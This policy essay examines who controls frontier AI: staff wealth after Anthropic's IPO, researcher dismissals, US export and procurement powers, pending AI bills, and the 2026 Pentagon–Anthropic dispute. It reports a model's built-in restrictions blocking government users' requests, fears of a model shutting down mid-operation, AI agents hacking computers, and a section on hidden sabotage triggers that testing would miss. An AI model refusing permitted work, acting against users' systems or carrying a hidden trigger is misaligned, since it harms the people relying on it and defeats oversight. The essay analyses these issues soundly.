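Anthropic's listing in November made its staff very rich. *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) estimates that they hold shares worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who have about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $17.5 million. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, so many others have much less than that average.

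Such wealth ties people to a company while they wait for it. An employee who leaves normally forfeits unvested shares, which the company has promised in return for future work. Even vested shares can be hard to sell. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in shares could therefore sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million a few months later, and would still hold $5.5 million whose value depends on the company's reputation. If they publicly warned about Anthropic's safety, they could reduce the value of their own shares.

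Once employees can sell their shares, the effect reverses. Someone with $5 million in ordinary investments could live on $200,000 a year, about the federal pay ceiling, and take a job at a university or a testing institute without lowering their standard of living. Kanchwala writes in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* that Amodei has reportedly worried that sudden wealth will distract staff from the mission. Rich employees who stay will at least do so by choice, and they will be less afraid of threats to dismiss them.

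Confidentiality terms can bind people after they leave a company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to give up OpenAI shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition after a public outcry, and two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked the company how it protected whistleblowers. Former employees still had ordinary duties of secrecy. Some of these duties are reasonable, since a rival or a hostile government would pay well for a company's methods, but the same terms can also apply to evidence of danger.

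In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an internal investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that they had breached its trust by violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

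The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that advanced AI can still be monitored. The three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

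OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the breach was serious. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their work required, in which case the rule needs examining. In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he had shown a document on safety and security to outside researchers, which he described as normal practice at the time. He also said the company told him that a security memo he had sent to the board was a major reason for the dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns.

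The law protects only some disclosures. A California act in force since January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to their own managers. The act doesn't include private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so an employee who wants to alert one has to rely on the company's permission. The October dismissals will have made some employees less sure they have it.

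### When AI does the research

Skilled people have this leverage because they are scarce, and AI may make them less so. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The minimum rule, under which the scarcest input determines output, gives a first approximation of what happens to staff. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 200 projects at once. Each project involves ten tasks, and each task needs one person. AI then takes over some of the tasks, and 100 researchers leave.

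| Tasks done by AI | Projects staff allow | Projects chips allow | Projects run | Projects lost in the walkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 of 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 8 of 10 | 500 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Automation at first makes each researcher more valuable, because each one supports more projects. With five tasks automated, the same walkout stops twice as many projects as before. With eight automated, it stops none, since 400 people are enough to keep every chip busy and the company could lose 600 without running fewer projects. If the company then bought enough chips for 1,000 projects, the number of people would again be the limit, and the walkout would stop 50 projects.

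The example assumes that researchers can switch tasks freely and that AI uses no chips of its own. If researchers couldn't switch freely, a specialist in the last task that AI can't do could stop all the work, while a colleague whose task AI has learned would have no such power. If AI used chips too, they would become scarce sooner.

Anthropic still hires and pays as if it were short of people. Yang reports that its workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its pay is extraordinarily high. But high pay is weaker evidence of scarcity at Anthropic than it would be at a poorer company, because staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Hiring plans would be better evidence. A developer that stopped recruiting researchers while its output kept rising would probably have reached the third row of the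 table.

Employees have influence through their shares as well as their labour. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its mission, if the employees vote with them. This gives the founders a reason to seek employees' support, but employees lose their votes as they sell their shares.

Researchers' other source of influence is what they know. A tester who finds that a model deceives its users can raise the alarm even if the company could replace the tester tomorrow. Automation threatens this influence too, because a company that runs its research with 50 people has fewer potential witnesses than one that needs 5,000, and the company decides who receives reports from AI systems that check other AI systems. Researchers who want a protected right to speak to outside evaluators therefore have a reason to demand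 it now, while a walkout would still harm their employers.

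## Legal powers that only governments have

A company that lets its staff talk to outside evaluators can later withdraw permission, so researchers who want a lasting right to that access need a law. Only governments can pass such a law or lawfully compel a firm that refuses. The US government already has several powers to compel firms, though Congress wrote most of them with factories, weapons or railways in mind.

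| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can compel | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | a national defence need, broadly defined | the president, through departments such as Commerce and Defense | a firm must fill government orders first or supply information | the firm |
| Export controls | a risk to security or foreign policy | Commerce, in consultation with other departments | a firm must get a licence before it sends or shares technology | affected firms, on narrow grounds |
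| Exclusion of suppliers | a risk that an adversary could sabotage or spy through a product | the head of an agency | contractors must keep the product out of certain government work | the supplier |
| Secrecy | expected harm to national security | classifying officials or the patent office | holders of government secrets and some inventors must keep silent | the inventor, or people who request the records |
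| Visas | a finding that someone's entry would harm US interests | the president and consular officers | a foreigner must stay out | US employers and relatives, rarely with success |
| Antitrust | a merger or practice that harms competition | usually a federal court, at the government's request | a firm must drop the merger or practice, or break up | the firm, before and after the ruling |
| Compulsory purchase | a public use that Congress has authorised | the authorised agency | an owner must sell at a fair price | the owner, over both the authority and the price |

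### Priority orders and the duty to report

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years. The act's main power lets a federal buyer put a priority rating on an order, which the supplier must fill before its other orders. If a cloud company had rented out all of its 100,000 chips and the Pentagon placed a rated order for 20,000, the company would have to move other customers off 20,000 chips. The Pentagon would pay the ordinary price, and the act would protect the company if the displaced customers sued.

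The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for something it doesn't sell. A cloud company clearly sells time on existing chips, so it couldn't use this exception to refuse an order for that. An order for a model retrained without its safeguards is harder to judge, because the developer can say it doesn't sell one. A court would have to decide how much a product can differ from what the supplier usually sells before the order becomes a demand for a new product.

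The act also lets the president collect information about industry. In October 2023 President Biden relied on this for part of Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. Grok 4, which took about five times as many operations to train, would have been covered. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s.

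Critics objected that Congress had meant this clause for surveys of industrial capacity, not for continuing supervision of a product. The courts never settled the point, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Biden had created the duty by executive order, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

### Export controls on chips and models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, and it can also tell a single firm by letter that a particular sale needs a licence. Under its "deemed export" rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country.

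Since October 2022 BIS has used these powers to limit China's supply of AI chips, but it has also loosened some limits. In January 2026 it issued a rule relaxing its policy on chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to ship these chips to China, but it now reviews applications case by case if they meet certain conditions. The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that wanted chips for use in other countries.

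Developers could get around these controls by renting chips instead of buying them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that would have required a licence to ship to Shanghai.

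### The remote-access rule, from text to effect

The rule that closed most of this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is whether a supplier of advanced chips knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If so, the supplier needs a licence to export or transfer the chips, anywhere in the world.

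"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold is 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 H100s. By the training-time formula given earlier, 760 H100s would need 52 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. The rule's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models, but at this level it also catches data centres that could only run models or train much smaller ones.

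Suppose a hypothetical operator in Malaysia lawfully bought 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Chinese companies. Those 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Renting out 100 more to these companies would raise the total to about 12.7 million. The operator would then need a licence, even though no chip has moved, because the rule covers changes of use. Dividing the 800 chips between two sites wouldn't avoid the requirement if a network lets the sites work as one, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Dividing them between unconnected sites would avoid it, but would make it much harder to train one large model on them.

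BIS puts the pressure on suppliers because it has little power over their Chinese customers. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips would hurt most operators far more than losing one group of customers. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

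A second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor. This may also push customers in those countries towards American suppliers. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access test.

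It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese developers. Much of that effect depends on whether suppliers can find out who their customers really are. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China after deals worth $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). If officials could miss diversion on that scale, they could also miss a front company renting 1,000 chips.

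The government made the rule with little outside scrutiny. It issued an "interim final rule", which binds firms at once and invites comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The 2018 act allows this by exempting export controls from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking, including the usual grounds for court review. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen such an arrangement.

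The law on access to models is less clear than the law on chips. BIS had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers, provided they can't download it. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls the legal basis unsettled, and one of Anthropic's customers sued within two weeks. The requirement is wider than the control that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had placed on the weights of some closed models. The government never enforced the control on weights, and the November rule removed it.

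### Suppliers, secrets and visas

A government can stop buying from a supplier, as any customer can, but it can also bar other firms from using the supplier's products in their government work. A statute on sensitive military systems lets the Pentagon exclude a product that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy, if it first finds in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A 2018 law allows similar orders across the government, and the supplier can contest those orders in a federal appeals court. The adversary requirement fits a foreign-controlled supplier much better than an American developer in a dispute over contract terms, such as Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply chain risk in March. An excluded supplier can still sell to everyone else, but a contractor that depends on military work may drop the product altogether to be safe.

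The US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which doesn't include a method that a private developer discovers with its own money. Two statutes also cover private work. Under one, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency asks, but frontier developers can avoid this by not applying for a patent. The other, the Atomic Energy Act, treats nuclear weapons design as secret even when a private person works it out, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. A developer that takes classified contracts does accept secrecy, and its cleared staff accept lifelong limits on what they may publish about that work.

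The US president may bar any class of foreigners whose entry he finds harmful to the country, a power the Supreme Court read very broadly in 2018. Trump used it in 2020 to bar graduate students and researchers with links to China's military, and in 2025 to impose a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The government can also restrict Americans' work through export controls, which since 2022 have required US citizens to get a licence before helping some advanced chip factories in China. None of these powers lets the government order a researcher to take a job.

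### Breaking up firms or buying them

Antitrust law lets the government act against a firm's size or conduct, but the government has to prove its case, which can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5. If the government sued a frontier developer or a cloud company today, the market would probably be very different by the time the case ended.

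Antitrust law can also obstruct caution. If the leading developers agreed to release models more slowly, a prosecutor or customer could accuse them of forming a cartel to restrict output. The Defense Production Act partly addresses this by giving firms a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement approved under the act. The government made such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. Without a new statute, the act could perhaps protect the agreement on pace that Amodei wants, but it couldn't make anyone join.

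Compulsory purchase is the strongest power and the hardest to use on a developer. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, and a president needs authority from Congress. In 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them. At the time, the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A surviving provision of the military draft law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but its wording suits a factory better than a research company.

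The price would also deter a government. Anthropic's staff alone hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, nearly a year's spending on the Apollo-sized national project described earlier, and the government would have to pay outside shareholders too. Patents are an exception, because the government may use a patented invention without the owner's consent, and the owner can then sue only for compensation. This helps little with a frontier model, whose value lies mostly in unpublished weights and methods.

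### What limits these powers

Officials need a statute that covers what they want to do, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Export controls are partly protected from challenge because they are exempt from ordinary judicial review. A challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded their powers under the act or violated the Constitution, as Anthropic's customer argued in June. Judges also hesitate to second-guess the government about threats to national security.

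Due process usually requires the government to notify a firm and give it a fair chance to respond before taking something from it. But an emergency order can achieve its purpose before a judge rules. The June restrictions kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public for 18 days, a long time for a business but much less than a lawsuit usually takes.

Free-speech law may protect some of what developers publish. US federal appeals courts concluded around 2000 that source code can count as speech. It is an open question whether this extends to model weights, since people don't read them. A rule that forbids researchers to publish a method is much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than one that forbids companies to sell an unsafe service.

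State law also limits Washington. An administration that wants to speed up AI can repeal its own rules but not California's, and only Congress can override state laws by statute. California can also bring its own lawsuits. According to Johnson, it has sued OpenAI over hacking by the company's agents in the summer.

Firms influence statutes while legislators are still drafting them. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the main House bill and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked Congress to create a power to block releases. He may have changed his mind or yielded to criticism, but legislators who rely on companies for technical drafting can't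 easily tell whether a company's advice serves safety or its commercial interest.

They rely on companies partly because the government employs few people who could do the work. The June order came after Amazon's security researchers reported a way around the models' safeguards, and Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated the report. Amazon supplies and invests in Anthropic, and also sells its own AI. An agency with its own testers could have checked the finding before deciding how to respond.

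### Why a power to stop or buy is not a power to build

These powers mostly give governments control over resources that already exist. A priority order gives a government project compute that a cloud company's other customers lose. An export ban keeps chips from a rival without adding any at home. Even seizing a developer would give the government only the chips, weights and contracts the developer had that day, and the weights would be out of date within months.

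A government that seized a developer would need its staff to keep it at the frontier, and they may resign together, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. The US Constitution forbids forced labour, and most of the staff would have good reason to leave if they were moved to the federal pay scale.

The Defense Production Act authorises the government to pay for new capacity through loans and advance purchases. Congress has to appropriate the money, and suppliers have to know how to build the capacity. These tools helped to expand aluminium and titanium production in the 1950s, when the government could specify what it wanted and metal companies knew how to make it. Loans can do the same for electrical transformers or a chip plant, but the government can't specify a research discovery in advance.

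Stopping a model takes much less knowledge than building one, so a government with few experts will tend to use bans. But nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded, and a domestic order does not bind a developer in China.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised uses of old statutes with powers designed for AI. As of mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. By early December, legislators had put forward three serious proposals for frontier models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

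| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Stage | revised version of a July bill | new Senate bill | discussion draft |
| Who tests models | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the developers |
| Power over release | government may block dangerous models | developer needs approval first | models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce secretary may block them |
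| Limits on the pace of development | no | no | yes |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, when a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that their July bill still sought uniform national standards, along with independent audits and incident reports that varied with a developer's size. Trahan's revised version seems stronger, but it appears to have lost its Republican sponsor for now, since Obernolte has not formally joined it.

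The revised FRONTIER Act would add least to the government's powers over ordinary releases, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still give officials two things they lack today: regular independent findings and a blocking power designed for AI models. MONITOR would reverse the burden by making developers wait for approval, so an agency that did nothing would in effect be refusing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called in September for independent monitors at every AI company.

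SAFE goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release, which would close the gap left by decisions such as OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities or inputs grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties.

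Under SAFE, the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it would grow about sixfold in that time. An emergency order also depends on the developer being able to shut its model down. A separate bill, described in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require the most powerful developers to keep the technical means to do so.

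Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require far more Republican support than one sponsor.

### For and against standing powers

Rasser argues that the choice today is between doing nothing and taking emergency measures. He wants a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with legal authority to impose proportionate remedies, enough money and staff, and protection from both industry and politicians. A proportionate remedy for a flaw in one feature might be to switch off that feature, whereas the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. He answers the objection that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that officials, who now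 have no such agency, already act on companies' unverified claims.

Adam Thierer argues against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which many firms try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. Officials who own or direct developers, he argues, have to choose which firms and technical methods to support before anyone knows which will work, and political pressure affects their choice. He also worries about free speech. He objects to partial government ownership as well, and prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

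Thierer's argument is strong against government ownership and against priority orders that would redesign a product. It is weaker against independent tests required of every frontier developer, since developers would still choose their own methods. SAFE's limits on the rate of progress fall between these cases. They would apply to everyone, but officials would have to decide how much progress is too much, and Thierer thinks they lack that kind of knowledge.

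Discovery by trial and error also works best when the people who make a mistake suffer most of the harm. Investors in a failed chatbot lose money, but an agent that attacks other people's computers harms people who never chose to take part. That is a good reason to give governments the power to stop such a model, but a much weaker reason to let officials choose which model the developer builds next.

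## Two disputes of 2026 over who decides

In 2026 the US government used two of these powers against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon excluded the company as a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of those models.

### The contract

The fullest public account of the first dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security work, and it cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after an 18-month check. Claude Gov's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive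 cyber operations, for example. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

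Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued that a company can refuse military business but can't become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, also said that Anthropic had told a December meeting that officers who needed an exception to one of its limits would have to call the company for permission in real time. His objection is fair, since an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. It is a good reason to buy a different model, and Anthropic had offered to make that switch easier.

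On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he said he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### Two announcements and two designations

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

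Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have destroyed Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's compute and also sell to the military, so they would have had to choose between the two customers. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer agreed that the announcement had no legal effect and could not explain why Hegseth had made it. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it.

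The measures with legal force were two designations that Hegseth made on 3 March under separate statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | a 2010 law on sensitive military systems | the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Where the Pentagon can exclude the supplier | national security systems | most purchases that involve information technology |
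| Where the supplier can sue | a federal district court | only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin struck it down in August | the appeals court upheld it in September |

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a law firm's guide for contractors, explains how the two designations differ in practice. A contractor's engineer might use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system. The government agreed in court that the section 3252 designation didn't forbid this. The section 4713 designation might, because the contract clause that enforces it bars an excluded product from any part of the work, even if the contractor never delivers the product. A contractor that discovers such a use has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it.

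### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended the one under section 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and vacated the designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker reported. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found the punishment it added to that choice illegal.

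To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The evidence of the government's motive was unusually direct. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had negotiated the contract. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after the designation, he told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Lin doubted that an official would write this to a company he actually suspected of planning sabotage.

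She also saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. The contradiction is weaker than it sounds and easier to explain than the email, because an army can need a product and distrust its maker. It would then have reason either to take control of the product or to stop relying on it.

The government replied that Anthropic had lost its trust by refusing the contract term and that publicity made no difference. The ultimatum gives this some support, because Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei published his refusal. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before that coverage began.

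Lin also held that section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic did not pose one. The Pentagon's files did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered, and the Pentagon admitted procedural errors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's decision

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

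On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

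Lin had read the same incidents differently. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

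The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference between the rulings. One refers to an "adversary", which is hard to apply to a company that openly limits its product, while the other refers to a "person", which certainly includes a company. The wording doesn't explain the disagreement about free speech, because both courts had to decide why the Pentagon acted. The majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic. If the Pentagon had both motives, the legal question is whether it would have gone as far against a company that refused in private. Michael's memo supports Lin's answer, because it lists the publicity among its reasons.

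Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. Her dissent concerned the act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She presumably thought Anthropic fell outside it, since at the May hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the same hearing, Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that they remain unpredictable. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every developer's models.

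On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's ruling would let the Pentagon exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what counts as a risk.

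The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime. The government appealed against the March injunction in the California case, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against the August ruling too.

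### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Engineers can check this, because it depends on who has access to which computers. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, or read what officers type into it. The weights do not change on their own. An update means delivering a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account and eventually retreated from the claim. In March, three weeks after Hegseth made the designation, the government's lawyer told Lin that an audit of the question was under way.

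The government kept a second claim, that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivery. This claim is harder to test. If a model refuses none of n realistic tasks, testers can be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than about 3/n of such tasks, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests. Such testing is useful for detecting ordinary refusals, like those that worried the appeals court, but much less useful against a saboteur, who would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try, such as a particular place name or date.

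The Pentagon would have the same difficulty with a model from OpenAI or Google. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining objection was its distrust of Anthropic, which engineers cannot measure. Lin pointed out in March that the company had been open about its limits, and that openness is a poor reason to suspect it of secret sabotage.

### What the first dispute cost

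Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The company made these forecasts for a lawsuit, and Lin's injunction blocked the widest measures before they could do their full damage. The designation that remains has not crippled Anthropic, which had two profitable quarters in 2026 and sold shares to the public in November.

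The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove a product that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". It had other suppliers, but parts of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Lin cited April news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

Researchers took part mainly through the courts. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the Washington case, although their employers stood to gain its business.

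| Actor | Could | Could not | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | exclude Claude and buy from others | make Anthropic accept the term by threatening it | replacing Claude, and two lawsuits |
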